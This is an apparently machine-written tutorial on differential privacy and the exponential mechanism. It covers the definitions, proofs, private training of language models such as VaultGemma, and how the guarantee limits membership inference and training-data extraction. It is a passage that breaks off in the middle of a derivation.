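# Can the Exponential Mechanism Limit What a Released Model Reveals About Its Training Records?

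## What is being protected, and from whom?

The exponential mechanism is a rule for choosing at random while revealing little about the data used to make the choice. Frank McSherry and Kunal Talwar published it in 2007. The rule takes a set of possible outcomes and a score for how useful each one is for a given dataset. It then draws one outcome with a probability that grows exponentially with its score, so good outcomes are likely but none is certain. The draw satisfies differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much any single item in the dataset can affect the result. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, lists the rule alongside the Laplace and Gaussian mechanisms, which add random noise to numbers. The limit matters for machine learning because a released model can contain details of the hospital records or private messages it was trained on.

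### Models, records and releases

A machine-learning model is a function with adjustable numbers in it, called parameters. A loss function measures how badly the model fits one training example x when the parameters have the values θ. Training searches for values that make the average loss over all N examples small:

L(θ) = (1/N) · [L(θ, x₁) + … + L(θ, x_N)]

A language model is a model of this kind that works on text. It gives every possible next token (a word or part of a word) a raw score, called a logit, and turns the scores into probabilities. It then draws a token using those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats.

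A record is one item of training data, and a privacy guarantee limits how much influence that item can have. The developer decides what counts as one item. In a hospital's data, it might be one patient's row. *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* (Abadi, McMahan and colleagues, 2016) counts an image together with its label. *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2020) treats each web page as one example for GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. *VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025), which describes Google's 1-billion-parameter language model of the same name, uses a sequence of 1,024 tokens, which may hold several short documents or only part of a long one. *How to DP-fy ML* (2023), a guide for practitioners, stresses this choice and distinguishes protecting one example from protecting everything one user contributed. A guarantee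 for a single sequence protects someone much less if their messages fill forty sequences.

A developer can release a model in two ways. It can publish the parameters, which lets anyone download the model, inspect every number and query it without limit, or it can keep the parameters on its own servers and answer questions that outsiders send in. Security researchers call these white-box and black-box access. Withholding the parameters helps protect the training records but doesn't guarantee their privacy. The experiments in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023) recovered training text from a commercial chatbot through its answers alone, and *The Trade-Offs of Private Prediction* (2020) cites several studies that reconstructed a model's parameters from a series of its predictions.

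Defences differ in whether they protect the model's parameters or only its answers. Private training adds randomness while the parameters are being learned, and as *Differentially Private Next-Token Prediction of Large Language Models* (2024) explains, this limits leakage even to an adversary who has all of them. Private prediction adds randomness to the answers and leaves the parameters unprotected, so it doesn't help a developer who wants to publish the model itself.

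### Two attacks

Membership inference means deciding whether a given record was in a model's training set. The attacker already has the record, but its membership can itself be sensitive. *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (Shokri, Stronati and colleagues, 2016) gives the standard example of a clinic that trains a model on patients with a certain disease. Learning that a person's record was in the training set can then reveal that the person has the disease. The paper's attack needs only query access to the model. The attacker trains "shadow" models that imitate the target, using data whose membership is known, and then trains a classifier to distinguish a model's behaviour on its training records from its behaviour on new ones. Against models that Google's and Amazon's services had built from 10,000 retail records, the attack reached median accuracies of 94% and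 74%, where guessing would give 50%. On hospital discharge data from Texas, it was right more than 70% of the time.

Extraction means getting a model to reproduce text from its training data. Carlini and colleagues generated large amounts of text from GPT-2 and picked out 1,800 passages to which it gave suspiciously high probability. More than 600 were verbatim training text, including one with a person's full name, email address, phone and fax numbers and physical address. The damage was small because GPT-2's training data came from the public web. The Korean company Scatter Lab, however, trained a chatbot on users' private messages from the KakaoTalk service. It tried to strip out identifying details, but the chatbot still repeated private conversations to strangers (Fioretto, Van Hentenryck and Ziani, 2025, *Overview and Fundamental Techniques*).

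Membership inference and data extraction are related, and attackers combine them. *On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction* (Al Sahili, Chehab and Tajeddine, 2025) describes the usual pipeline, in which an attacker prompts the model with the start of a passage, collects many continuations, and uses membership inference to pick the one most likely to be real training text. But the paper also cites work by Hayes and colleagues in which a record's exposure to membership inference did not directly track its risk of extraction, so a low score on one attack is poor evidence about the other.

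Some harms involve neither attack. Fioretto and colleagues imagine a smoker who joins an early study of smoking and cancer. The study finds a link, and the smoker's insurer raises the premium, but the study would have found the same link without that one participant. This isn't a breach under differential privacy, which limits how much the results can differ depending on whether a person's record was used.

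### The definition

Two datasets are neighbouring if they differ in exactly one record. Let M be a random procedure, such as a training algorithm, that takes a dataset and produces an output. M satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for every pair of neighbouring datasets D and D′ and every set S of possible outputs,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

Changing one record can multiply the probability of any result by at most e^ε, apart from a small allowance δ. Because D and D′ can swap places, the bound applies in both directions. The probabilities can differ by up to about 11% at ε = 0.1, a factor of 2.7 at ε = 1, and a factor of 148 at ε = 5, which is a weak limit. Practitioners usually set δ far below one divided by the number of records. The exponential mechanism has δ = 0, which researchers call pure differential privacy.

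An old survey technique illustrates the definition. A respondent facing an embarrassing yes-or-no question flips a coin in private and answers truthfully if it lands tails. If it lands heads, the respondent flips again and says "yes" for heads and "no" for tails. Someone with the embarrassing trait therefore says "yes" with probability 3/4, and someone without it with probability 1/4. Having the trait changes the probability of either answer by at most a factor of three, so ε = ln 3, or about 1.1, and δ = 0. The interviewer gets some evidence about each person, but not proof, and can still estimate how common the trait is in the group.

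"Differ in one record" can mean two things. Under add/remove adjacency, one dataset has a record that the other lacks. Under exchange adjacency, the datasets have the same size, but one record has different contents. Exchanging a record is equivalent to removing one and adding another, so a guarantee of ε under add/remove adjacency may weaken to 2ε under exchange adjacency. Two published values of ε are therefore directly comparable only if they use the same definition.

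The definition assumes a very strong adversary. Fioretto and colleagues note that the guarantee holds against someone with unlimited computing power and full knowledge of the algorithm, and Abadi and colleagues also allow the adversary to control all the other training records. In the setting considered here, the developer is trusted to hold the raw records and run the procedure honestly. Differential privacy does not stop a thief from copying the training data from the developer's servers, so that risk has to be handled by ordinary security.

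### Three rules for using the guarantee

Post-processing a private output cannot weaken its privacy guarantee, as long as it doesn't use the private data again. If a developer trains a model's parameters privately, the guarantee also covers every answer the model gives, every compressed copy, and every attack that works from the parameters.

Privacy losses add up when several procedures use the same records, a property called *composition*. A developer who releases two models from one dataset, each with ε = 1, has a guarantee of ε = 2 for the pair. When δ = 0 and the runs are independent, the probability of a pair of outputs is the product of the separate probabilities, so the factors e^ε multiply and their exponents add. Nonzero δs also add, as *Advances in Differential Privacy and Differentially Private Machine Learning* (2024) sets out. More refined theorems give smaller totals over many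 steps.

By group privacy, a procedure that is ε-differentially private for a single record is kε-differentially private for k records together. *Differential Privacy Overview and Fundamental Techniques* (2024), the preprint of the chapter by Fioretto and colleagues, proves this for δ = 0 by changing one dataset into the other a record at a time and multiplying the bound by e^ε at each step. If a patient has five rows in a hospital's data, a per-row guarantee of ε = 1 becomes ε = 5 for that patient.

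### A property of the procedure

Differential privacy is a property of the random procedure that produces a model. A finished model is a single draw from the models that the procedure could have produced, and ε cannot be found by inspecting its parameters. *Lowering the cost of anonymization*, a PhD thesis, says that one of the core insights of differential privacy is that the definition should apply to the mechanism and not to its output.

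Suppose two developers publish identical parameter files. The first drew the file from a procedure with a small ε. The second used ordinary training with no randomness, and would have published a different file if a particular record had been missing. An adversary who knows the second developer's procedure and all the other records can rerun the training with and without that record and see which run produces the published file, which reveals whether the record was used. The same adversary learns almost nothing about whether the first developer used the record, even though the two files are identical.

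The same reasoning explains why exact releases fail to protect privacy. Fioretto and colleagues give the example of a company that truthfully announces an average salary of $500,000 for its 25 employees, hires one more person, and announces a new average of $505,000. Anyone who sees both announcements can calculate that the new employee earns $630,000, although neither average reveals this on its own.

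### The usual method: DP-SGD

Most private training uses DP-SGD, which Abadi and colleagues introduced in 2016. In each step of ordinary training, the algorithm picks a random batch of records, computes each record's gradient (the direction in which the loss rises fastest) and moves the parameters a small distance in the direction opposite to the average gradient. DP-SGD also clips each record's gradient, shrinking any that is longer than a set length C, so that no record can move the parameters far. It then adds Gaussian noise, scaled to C, to hide the influence that remains. An accounting method tracks the privacy loss over all the steps. In one example with 10,000 steps, each using about 1% of the data, the accounting by Abadi and colleagues gave ε ≈ 1.26 at δ = 10⁻⁵, while the best earlier theorem gave 9.34 for the same training run.

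VaultGemma shows that DP-SGD can now protect a language model's training data, but with a loss of factual accuracy. Sinha and colleagues pretrained the model entirely with DP-SGD and reached ε ≤ 2.0 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for each 1,024-token sequence. To test for memorization, they prompted it with 50-token openings from about a million training samples and checked whether it produced the next 50 tokens. They detected no exact or approximate memorization, while every earlier Gemma model showed some. On TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge, VaultGemma scored 11.2, compared with 39.8 for the non-private Gemma 3 of similar size. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) also found that VaultGemma stated a larger share of inaccurate facts than every non-private Gemma model in the comparison.

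### Where a random choice can go

Bridges, Tombs and Stanley (2023), in *Are Normalizing Flows the Key to Unlocking the Exponential Mechanism?*, call DP-SGD "wasteful by design". It counts a privacy loss at every step, as if the developer meant to publish all the gradients, when the developer needs only the final model. They propose instead to treat every possible setting of the parameters θ as a candidate, score each by how well it fits the private records, and draw one at random according to the scores. This single draw would replace thousands of noisy steps and would have δ = 0, but it is hard to draw from so large a set.

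A developer who has already trained several models and wants to release the best one has a much smaller set of choices. The candidates are the finished models, and the score might be each model's accuracy on a set of private records. Drawing from a short list is easy, but the developer has to ask whose records the draw protects, since they have already used some records to train the candidates.

The last opportunity to apply the exponential mechanism is when a deployed language model picks each token of its answer. Ordinary sampling already makes a token's probability grow exponentially with its logit, which closely resembles the exponential mechanism with the logit as the score. But a privacy guarantee requires a bound on how far one training record can move any logit. Even with that bound, this is private prediction, which protects only the model's outputs, so the parameters have to stay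 secret. Each new token also adds to the privacy loss.

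## How does the exponential mechanism work, and why is it private?

### A price that noise would ruin

The exponential mechanism began as a way to set prices. A seller of a product that costs almost nothing to copy, such as a music file, asks potential buyers what they would pay and then sets one price for everyone. The buyers' answers are the private data. In *Mechanism Design via Differential Privacy*, McSherry and Talwar (2007) point out that one buyer's answer can greatly change the best price, and that a slightly wrong price can wipe out the revenue.

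The usual way to protect a number is the Laplace mechanism, which adds random noise to it. *Differential Privacy II* (Smith and Ullman, 2021), a set of lecture notes, shows why this fails for prices. If every buyer would pay up to $0.70 for a song, $0.70 is the best price and $0.69 is nearly as good, but at $0.71 nobody buys. Adding noise to the best price would often raise it above $0.70.

The noise would also have to be large. Suppose 50 people would pay up to $1.00 and another 50 would pay up to $0.50, so either price brings in $50. One more buyer who would pay $1.00 makes $1.00 the best price, and one more who would pay only $0.50 makes $0.50 the best price. One buyer's answer can therefore move the best price by 50 cents, and the noise would have to hide that change.

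The revenue at any fixed price is much more stable, because one buyer can change it by no more than the price itself. McSherry and Talwar therefore scored each price by the revenue it would bring and randomized the choice among prices, instead of adding noise to the prices themselves. This also works for outcomes that can't have noise added to them, such as a name or a diagnosis.

The word "mechanism" comes from mechanism design, the branch of economics that studies rules for people who may lie to get a better result. Differential privacy gives a buyer little reason to lie, since one buyer's answer barely changes the probability of any price. Avigad (2008) states in seminar slides on the paper that if a buyer's satisfaction with the result runs from 0 to 1, lying can raise its expected value by at most e^ε − 1, or about 0.1 when ε = 0.1.

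### The rule

The developer first fixes a candidate set and a utility function u(D, r), which gives candidate r a score on dataset D. The sensitivity Δ is the most that one record can change the score of any candidate:

Δ = max |u(D, r) − u(D′, r)|, over all candidates r and all neighbouring datasets D and D′

The exponential mechanism then gives each candidate a weight

w(D, r) = exp(ε · u(D, r) / (2Δ)) · μ(r)

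and draws one candidate with probability w(D, r) / Z(D), where Z(D) is the sum of all the weights. The factor μ(r), called the base measure, is a weighting that the developer chooses without looking at the private data. For a short list it is usually the same for every candidate and cancels out. The candidate set can also be infinite or continuous, as long as Z(D), which becomes an integral in the continuous case, is finite for every dataset.

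An increase of 2Δ/ε in a candidate's score multiplies its weight by e. When ε is very small, the draw depends almost entirely on the base measure, and when ε is large, the best candidate is almost always chosen. The 2007 paper used the weight exp(ε · u) · μ(r), which guarantees 2εΔ-differential privacy. Later work rescaled the exponent so that the guarantee is ε.

In *Choosing things privately with the exponential mechanism*, Ted Desfontaines explains informally why the weights are exponential. In a poll on the year's best science-fiction book, one book has 50 votes, two have 49 and another has 47. If the organisers always announce the book with the most votes, a book with 49 has no chance. One extra voter could bring it level with the leader, and it would then win a random tie-break half the time. Differential privacy doesn't allow a probability to rise from zero to one half for any finite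 ε.

Now let ε = ln 2, so that one voter can at most double or halve any probability. A book with 49 votes is one voter away from a tie with the leader, so it must get at least half the leader's probability. The book with 47 votes is three voters away, so it must get at least an eighth. The organisers want to give the losing books as little probability as they can, and halving it for each missing vote is about the steepest drop that privacy allows.

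### The proof

Take two neighbouring datasets D and D′ and any candidate r. The ratio of its two probabilities splits into two factors:

Pr[M(D) = r] / Pr[M(D′) = r] = [w(D, r) / w(D′, r)] · [Z(D′) / Z(D)]

The base measure cancels in the left-hand factor, leaving exp(ε · (u(D, r) − u(D′, r)) / (2Δ)). The two scores differ by at most Δ, so this factor is at most e^(ε/2).

The right-hand factor is the ratio of the two normalising sums. Each weight in Z(D′) is at most e^(ε/2) times the matching weight in Z(D), for the same reason, so the ratio of the sums is at most e^(ε/2).

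Multiplying the two factors gives a ratio of at most e^ε. This bound holds for each outcome, so adding the outcomes' probabilities extends it to any set of outcomes, and swapping D and D′ gives the same bound in the other direction. The mechanism therefore satisfies the definition of differential privacy with δ = 0.

The exponent contains a 2 because one record can change both factors at once. In the worst case, a record raises one unlikely candidate's score by Δ and lowers every other score by Δ. This cannot happen in a poll where each person can vote for as many books as they like, because adding a voter can only raise scores and removing one can only lower them. Desfontaines notes that the developer can then drop the 2 and use exp(ε · u / Δ), which favours good candidates more strongly for the same ε. This works under add/remove adjacency. If neighbouring datasets can differ by a changed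 vote, one book can gain while another loses, so the 2 has to stay.

### An example with three candidates

Suppose a hospital wants to announce which of three conditions is most common among its patients. Each patient's row lists one condition, and the utility of a condition is the number of patients who have it. Changing one row alters any count by at most 1, so Δ = 1. The hospital sets ε = 1. The counts for conditions A, B and C are 40, 38 and 30, and then one patient's row changes from A to B.

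| Condition | Count before | Probability before | Count after | Probability after | Larger probability ÷ smaller |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 0.727 | 39 | 0.497 | 1.46 |
| B | 38 | 0.268 | 39 | 0.497 | 1.86 |
| C | 30 | 0.005 | 30 | 0.006 | 1.13 |

Every ratio is below e, or about 2.72, as the guarantee requires. The probability of C changes even though its count does not, because the normalising sum changes. An attacker who knows every other row and sees the hospital announce B learns a little about the last patient, because the announcement is 1.86 times as likely if that patient has B as if the patient has A.

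Without the 2 in the exponent, the hospital would choose B with probability 0.119 before the change and 0.500 after it. The probability would grow by a factor of 4.19, which is more than the factor of e (about 2.72) that ε = 1 allows.

### How good is the choice?

A uniform random draw would be perfectly private and useless, so the mechanism also needs a guarantee of quality. For d candidates with equal base weights, Smith and Ullman prove that, with probability at least 1 − β, the chosen candidate's score falls short of the best score by at most

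(2Δ/ε) · (ln d + ln(1/β))

A candidate is bad if its shortfall is at least this large. Each bad candidate has at most β/d times the weight of the best candidate. There are at most d − 1 bad candidates, so the mechanism picks one with probability less than β.

For the hospital, with d = 3 and β = 0.05, the bound is about 8.2. The hospital therefore has at least a 95% chance of announcing a condition with at least 32 patients. Condition C has fewer than 32, so the theorem implies that the hospital announces it with probability at most 5%. The actual probability is only 0.5%.

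Smith and Ullman apply the bound to a vote on a mascot's name, with 100 candidate names and ε = 0.5. With 99% probability, the chosen name's total is within about 37 votes of the highest total. Publishing all 100 totals with Laplace noise would require noise of typical size 200 on each one, because a single voter can change every total.

The bound does not depend on the number of voters, so adding records makes the choice relatively better at the same ε. A shortfall of 37 votes could overturn a large majority in a poll of 100 people, but it is under 0.4% of a poll of 10,000. The bound grows only logarithmically with the number of candidates, so going from 100 names to a million raises it from about 37 votes to about 74.

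The theorem limits the loss of score but doesn't guarantee that the top candidate wins. In the hospital example, the second-placed condition wins more than a quarter of the time. A better proof couldn't improve the bound by much in the worst case. *Permute-and-Flip* (McKenna and Sheldon, 2020) shows that for some sets of scores the expected shortfall is at least a quarter of the usual upper limit, (2Δ/ε) · ln d.

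### Two ways to make the draw

A developer can run the exponential mechanism without calculating any probabilities by adding independent random noise to each candidate's score and announcing the candidate with the highest noisy score. The result has exactly the same distribution as the exponential mechanism with equal base weights if the noise follows a Gumbel distribution with scale 2Δ/ε, for which the probability of a value below x is exp(−e^(−εx/(2Δ))).

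Adding Gumbel noise to each score and choosing the highest gives the same probabilities as the exponential mechanism, which can be shown with alarm clocks. If each candidate has a clock that rings at a random moment, at an average rate equal to the candidate's weight, the probability that a particular clock rings first is its rate divided by the sum of all the rates. This is the exponential mechanism's formula. The negative logarithm of a clock's ringing time, multiplied by 2Δ/ε, is the candidate's score plus Gumbel noise, so the first clock to ring belongs to the candidate with the highest noisy score. The developer announces only the winner. Publishing all the noisy scores would reveal much more, and the guarantee of ε does not cover it.

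McKenna and Sheldon's permute-and-flip is a close relative that often chooses better. It goes through the candidates in random order and flips a biased coin for each. The coin lands heads with probability

exp(ε · (u(D, r) − best score) / (2Δ))

and the first candidate to get heads wins. The best candidate's coin always lands heads, so the procedure always ends. The exponential mechanism is equivalent to a version in which a rejected candidate goes back into the pool and can come up again. Permute-and-flip removes it, which leaves weak candidates fewer opportunities to win.

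McKenna and Sheldon prove that permute-and-flip has the same ε guarantee as the exponential mechanism and that its expected shortfall is never larger. In a family of worst-case scores, the exponential mechanism's expected shortfall was up to twice as large. With the hospital's original counts, permute-and-flip chooses A, B and C with probabilities 0.814, 0.184 and 0.003, which reduces the expected shortfall from 0.58 patients to 0.40.

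Permute-and-flip also has a noisy-score form. *The Permute-and-Flip Mechanism is Identical to Report-Noisy-Max with Exponential Noise* (2021) proves that it matches adding noise to each score from an exponential distribution, which is never negative, with mean 2Δ/ε. (Smith and Ullman's notes mistakenly give the noise as Laplace.) Permute-and-flip needs a finite list of candidates, while the exponential mechanism can also draw from a continuous set, such as all possible values of a model's parameters.

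### Bounded range

The exponential mechanism has a stronger privacy property than ε alone expresses. For each outcome r, define the privacy loss as the logarithm of the ratio of its two probabilities:

f(r) = ln( Pr[M(D) = r] / Pr[M(D′) = r] )

Differential privacy requires every f(r) to lie between −ε and ε, an interval of width 2ε. Rogers and Steinke (2021) show in *A Better Privacy Analysis of the Exponential Mechanism* that the exponential mechanism's losses always lie in an interval of width ε. The interval's position can depend on the two datasets, but not on the outcome. They call this property ε-bounded range and credit the idea to earlier work by David Durfee and Rogers.

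The proof takes the logarithm of the ratio used earlier:

f(r) = (ε/(2Δ)) · (u(D, r) − u(D′, r)) + ln( Z(D′) / Z(D) )

The last term is the same for every outcome, so it only shifts the interval. The other term lies between −ε/2 and ε/2, which gives the interval a width of ε. The probabilities on each dataset add up to 1, so they cannot all rise or all fall together, and the interval must therefore contain zero.

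In the hospital example, the privacy losses for A, B and C are about 0.38, −0.62 and −0.12. The gap between the largest and the smallest is exactly 1, the chosen ε. Because the gap can't exceed ε, if one outcome gave the strongest evidence that ε = 1 allows in favour of the original dataset, no outcome could give any evidence against it. This restriction also lowers the limit on how well an attacker can infer membership.

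Permute-and-flip lacks this property. For the same two datasets, its losses are about 0.49, −1.00 and −0.23, a spread of 1.49. The probability of B rises from 0.184 to 0.498, a factor of 2.714, which is just under the limit of e. Permute-and-flip is more accurate because it uses more of the privacy loss that differential privacy allows.

### What bounded range saves over many draws

The narrower interval helps most when a developer uses the mechanism many times. Zero-concentrated differential privacy, or zCDP, is a way of measuring privacy loss that suits this case. Draw an outcome from M(D) and let Z be its privacy loss, so that Z is a random number. The procedure satisfies ρ-zCDP if, for every pair of neighbouring datasets and every λ > 0,

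E[exp(λZ)] ≤ exp(λ(λ + 1)ρ)

Here E means the average over the random draw. The condition makes large losses at least as rare as they would be under a Gaussian distribution with mean ρ and variance 2ρ. When several procedures are combined, their values of ρ add.

Any procedure with pure ε-differential privacy satisfies zCDP with ρ = ε²/2. Rogers and Steinke give a short proof that ε-bounded range reduces this to ε²/8. It uses Hoeffding's lemma, a standard result about random numbers confined to an interval. For a loss confined to an interval of width ε, the lemma gives

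E[exp(λZ)] ≤ exp(λ · E[Z] + λ² · ε²/8)

We still need to bound the average loss E[Z]. Setting λ = −1 makes the left side E[exp(−Z)], which equals 1 because it is the sum of the probabilities on the other dataset. The inequality then becomes E[Z] ≤ ε²/8. Substituting this into the lemma gives the bound exp(λ(λ + 1) · ε²/8), as the definition of zCDP requires.

Because the bounded-range value of ρ is a quarter of the general value, a developer can make four times as many draws for the same total ρ. Suppose the developer makes 100 draws, each with ε = 0.1. Adding the ε values gives a total of 10. The standard conversion from zCDP to ordinary differential privacy is ε = ρ + 2√(ρ · ln(1/δ)). With δ = 10⁻⁶, the general value of ρ gives a total ε of about 5.8, and the bounded-range value gives about 2.8. These lower totals require a nonzero δ. For a single draw, the original guarantee, with δ =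 0, is simpler and stronger.

Harrison and Manurangsi (2025), in *Exact zCDP Characterizations for Fundamental Differentially Private Mechanisms*, found the exact worst-case cost for procedures with ε-bounded range:

ρ = ε/(e^ε − 1) + ln((e^ε − 1)/ε) − 1

At ε = 1 this is 0.123, almost the same as ε²/8 = 0.125. The corresponding exact values for the Laplace mechanism and for the worst procedure with pure ε-differential privacy are 0.368 and 0.462. The formula ε²/8 is less accurate when the guarantee is weak. At ε = 5 it gives 3.13, while the exact value is 2.42.

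In *Optimal Differential Privacy Composition for Exponential Mechanisms and the Cost of Adaptivity* (2019), Dong, Durfee and Rogers calculated the tightest possible bounds on the total privacy loss from repeated use. They also showed that for some common scores, such as counts of how many people have each attribute, the exponential mechanism is equivalent to a generalised form of the coin-flipping survey technique, meaning that anyone can convert the output of one into the output of the other without seeing the data.

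Permute-and-flip is therefore the natural choice for a single draw from a short list, but the exponential mechanism may be better when a developer makes many draws and tracks the total privacy loss with zCDP.

### Every purely private procedure has this form

Any procedure M with ε-differential privacy and δ = 0 is an exponential mechanism for some utility function. Define the utility of an outcome as the logarithm of its probability under M:

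u(D, r) = ln Pr[M(D) = r]

Differential privacy means that changing one record can change this logarithm by at most ε, so the sensitivity of u is at most ε. Drawing outcomes with weights exp(u(D, r)) gives back the original probabilities. In the coin-flipping survey, for example, the utility of "yes" is ln(3/4) for a respondent with the embarrassing trait and ln(1/4) for a respondent without it. The difference is ln 3, which is the survey's ε.

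The general proof gives only a 2ε guarantee for these weights, because it allows for a change in the normalising sum. Here the sum is always 1, so the guarantee remains ε. Smith and Ullman describe the same improvement for the Laplace mechanism, whose normalising sum doesn't depend on the data either.

This result doesn't cover procedures that need a nonzero δ. DP-SGD, for example, adds Gaussian noise, which can produce rare values whose log-probability changes by an arbitrarily large amount between neighbouring datasets. The utility defined above would then have no finite sensitivity.

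The result also does little to help design a good procedure, because the utility function is derived from a procedure that someone has already found. A developer starting from scratch has to invent a utility function that gives useful outcomes high scores and that no single record can change much. For many tasks, the obvious function is too sensitive to single records, and a less sensitive one may measure the wrong thing.

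Even with a good score, making the draw can be impractical. *Data Analytics with Differential Privacy* (2023) calls the mechanism "a double-edged sword" because it is so general that its output distribution can be arbitrarily complex. For example, a statistician choosing the best 10 of 1,000 explanatory variables has about 2.6 × 10²³ possible sets to choose from. The utility theorem still gives a useful guarantee, because its error bound depends on the natural logarithm of this number, which is only about 54, but no computer can list all the sets and calculate their weights.

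*On the Computational Complexity of Private High-dimensional Model Selection* (2023) uses Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) for this kind of problem. MCMC is a random walk from candidate to candidate that visits each one with a frequency approaching its correct probability. The walk is efficient there because the method exploits the special structure of linear models. However, the walk produces only approximate draws, and the privacy proof assumes exact ones.

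### What the proof depends on

The developer has to fix the candidate set without using the private data. The proof depends on the ratio of an outcome's probabilities on two datasets, and that ratio is infinite if the outcome is available on only one of them. In the book poll, the organisers could safely use a publisher's list of the year's titles. If they built the list from voters' write-in titles, announcing an obscure book would prove that somebody had named it. The base measure has to be independent of the private data for the same reason.

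The sensitivity must be the worst case over all possible datasets, including ones very unlike the developer's own. If the developer assumes Δ = 1 but one record can change a score by 3, the real guarantee is 3ε. If one record can change a score by any amount, the mechanism provides no privacy guarantee.

Using local sensitivity in place of Δ can reveal which of two neighbouring datasets the developer holds. Local sensitivity is the most that one record can change the scores starting from the actual dataset. It is often smaller than Δ and would give better choices, but it can differ between the two datasets. Suppose ε = 1 and the better of two candidates leads by 20 points on both datasets, but the local sensitivity is 1 on the first and 10 on the second. The weaker candidate then wins with probability 0.00005 on the first dataset and 0.27 on the second, a ratio of nearly 6,000. Chaves, Farias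 and colleagues (2025) prove in *Differentially Private Selection using Smooth Sensitivity* that even smooth sensitivity, a version that changes only gradually between neighbouring datasets, cannot simply replace Δ in the exponential mechanism. They designed a different noisy-score method that uses it.

The draw has to follow the stated probabilities exactly. Computers normally store numbers such as e^(−3.7) with rounding errors, and *Implementing the Exponential Mechanism with Base-2 Differential Privacy* (2019) demonstrates two kinds of attack on straightforward implementations that can use those errors to distinguish two neighbouring datasets with high probability. The paper replaces powers of e with powers of 2, which lets the program calculate the weights exactly. Approximate methods such as MCMC introduce a larger error, which the developer has to bound and include in the guarantee,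 usually as a nonzero δ.

ε covers one draw and the announcement of its result. Every further draw from the same private data adds to the total privacy loss. This includes draws the developer rejects before trying again, if the decision to reject depends on the private records or on the result. Publishing the winner's exact score, such as condition A's count of 40, is a separate release, as unprotected as the company's exact average salaries were.

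## How far does the guarantee limit membership inference?

Differential privacy limits how confident an attacker can become about one record's membership and how often an attack can be right. Both limits hold for every attack, because an attack on a released model is post-processing.

### What an attacker can come to believe

Take the clinic that trains a model on patients with a certain disease. Before the release, an attacker thinks there is a probability p that a neighbour's record is in the training set, so the odds of membership are p/(1 − p). By Bayes' rule, seeing the released model θ changes the odds as follows:

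odds after = odds before × Pr[θ | record in] / Pr[θ | record out]

The two probabilities on the right belong to neighbouring datasets. When δ = 0, their ratio lies between e^−ε and e^ε, so the attacker's odds can rise or fall by a factor of e^ε at most. Turning odds back into probabilities gives

belief after ≤ p / (p + e^−ε · (1 − p))

Suppose ε = 1. An attacker who starts with a 50% probability that a neighbour's record was in the training data can reach at most 73.1%, and one who starts at 1% can reach at most 2.7%. The guarantee also limits how far the probability can fall. The attacker who starts at 50% can't drop below 26.9%, so they can't use the model to rule out that the record was in the training data.

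*Bounding Membership Inference* (Thudi, Shumailov and colleagues, 2022) proves this bound for any starting probability. *Practical Bayes-Optimal Membership Inference Attacks* (Lassila, Östman and colleagues, 2025) derives the same formula as a limit on the best possible attack. An older bound, which Thudi and colleagues trace to *White-box vs Black-box* (2019), lets the attacker's belief rise by at most ε/4. At ε = 1, the older bound is nearly as tight for an attacker who starts at 50% (75% instead of 73.1%), but much looser for one who starts at 1% (26% instead of 2.7%).

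### How often an attack can be right

A membership inference attacker guesses whether a record was in the training data. The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of members they correctly call members, and the false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of non-members they wrongly call members. The membership advantage is TPR − FPR, which is 0 for random guessing and 1 for a perfect attack.

Let D contain the record and let D′ be the neighbouring dataset without it. Let S be the set of models for which the attacker answers "member". Then TPR is the probability that training on D gives a model in S, and FPR is the same probability for D′. Applying the definition of differential privacy to S gives

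TPR ≤ e^ε · FPR + δ

Applying it to all the models outside S, with the datasets swapped, gives

1 − FPR ≤ e^ε · (1 − TPR) + δ

Adding the two inequalities and writing Adv for TPR − FPR gives 1 + Adv ≤ e^ε · (1 − Adv) + 2δ, which rearranges to

Adv ≤ (e^ε − 1 + 2δ) / (e^ε + 1)

This bound comes from Humphries, Rafuse and colleagues (2020), *Investigating Membership Inference Attacks under Data Dependencies*. With δ = 0 it equals tanh(ε/2), the hyperbolic tangent, which rises from 0 towards 1 as ε grows. No bound that depends on ε alone can be better, because the coin-flipping survey reaches this one. An interviewer who takes "yes" at face value has an advantage of 3/4 − 1/4 = 1/2, and with the survey's e^ε = 3 the formula also gives (3 − 1)/(3 + 1) = 1/2.

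In *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning*, Yeom, Giacomelli and colleagues (2017) introduced membership advantage and proved an earlier bound of e^ε − 1. Their proof limits the advantage to (e^ε − 1) times the share of members that the attacker misses, then replaces that share with 1. This makes the bound loose for strong attacks, which miss few members. The bound reaches 1, the maximum possible advantage, at ε ≈ 0.69, so it gives no useful limit beyond that point. Erlingsson and colleagues later improved it to 1 − e^−ε · (1 − δ). At ε = 1, their bound is 0.63, while the bound of Humphries and colleagues is 0.46.

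The table shows the limits for any procedure with ε-differential privacy and δ = 0.

| ε | Highest belief from 50% | Highest belief from 1% | Highest advantage | Highest TPR when FPR is 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 1.1% | 0.05 | 0.11% |
| 1 | 73.1% | 2.7% | 0.46 | 0.27% |
| 2 | 88.1% | 6.9% | 0.76 | 0.74% |
| 8 | 99.97% | 96.8% | 0.999 | 99.97% |

The last column matters because an attack can be dangerous even when its advantage is small. Suppose an attacker identifies 10% of members and wrongly accuses 0.1% of non-members. The advantage is 0.099, but if half the candidates are members, 99% of the accusations are correct. An advantage limit of 0.46 would allow this attack, but the inequality TPR ≤ e^ε · FPR rules it out at ε = 1, because at that false-positive rate the attacker can identify at most 0.27% of members.

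At ε = 8 the guarantee puts almost no limit on membership inference, and even VaultGemma's ε = 2 allows an attacker an advantage of up to 0.76. These are upper bounds, and the attacks that researchers have measured on independent records usually achieve a much smaller advantage.

### A tighter limit for the exponential mechanism

Durfee and Rogers (2019) introduced bounded range in *Practical Differentially Private Top-k Selection with Pay-what-you-get Composition*. This property keeps the exponential mechanism's log probability ratios within an interval of length ε, which lowers the limit on membership advantage.

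Write P(r) for the probability of outcome r when the record is in the dataset, and Q(r) for its probability when the record is out. Bounded range means that for any two outcomes r and s,

P(r) · Q(s) ≤ e^ε · Q(r) · P(s)

Let r run over the outcomes for which the attacker answers "member", let s run over all the others, and add up the inequalities. The result is

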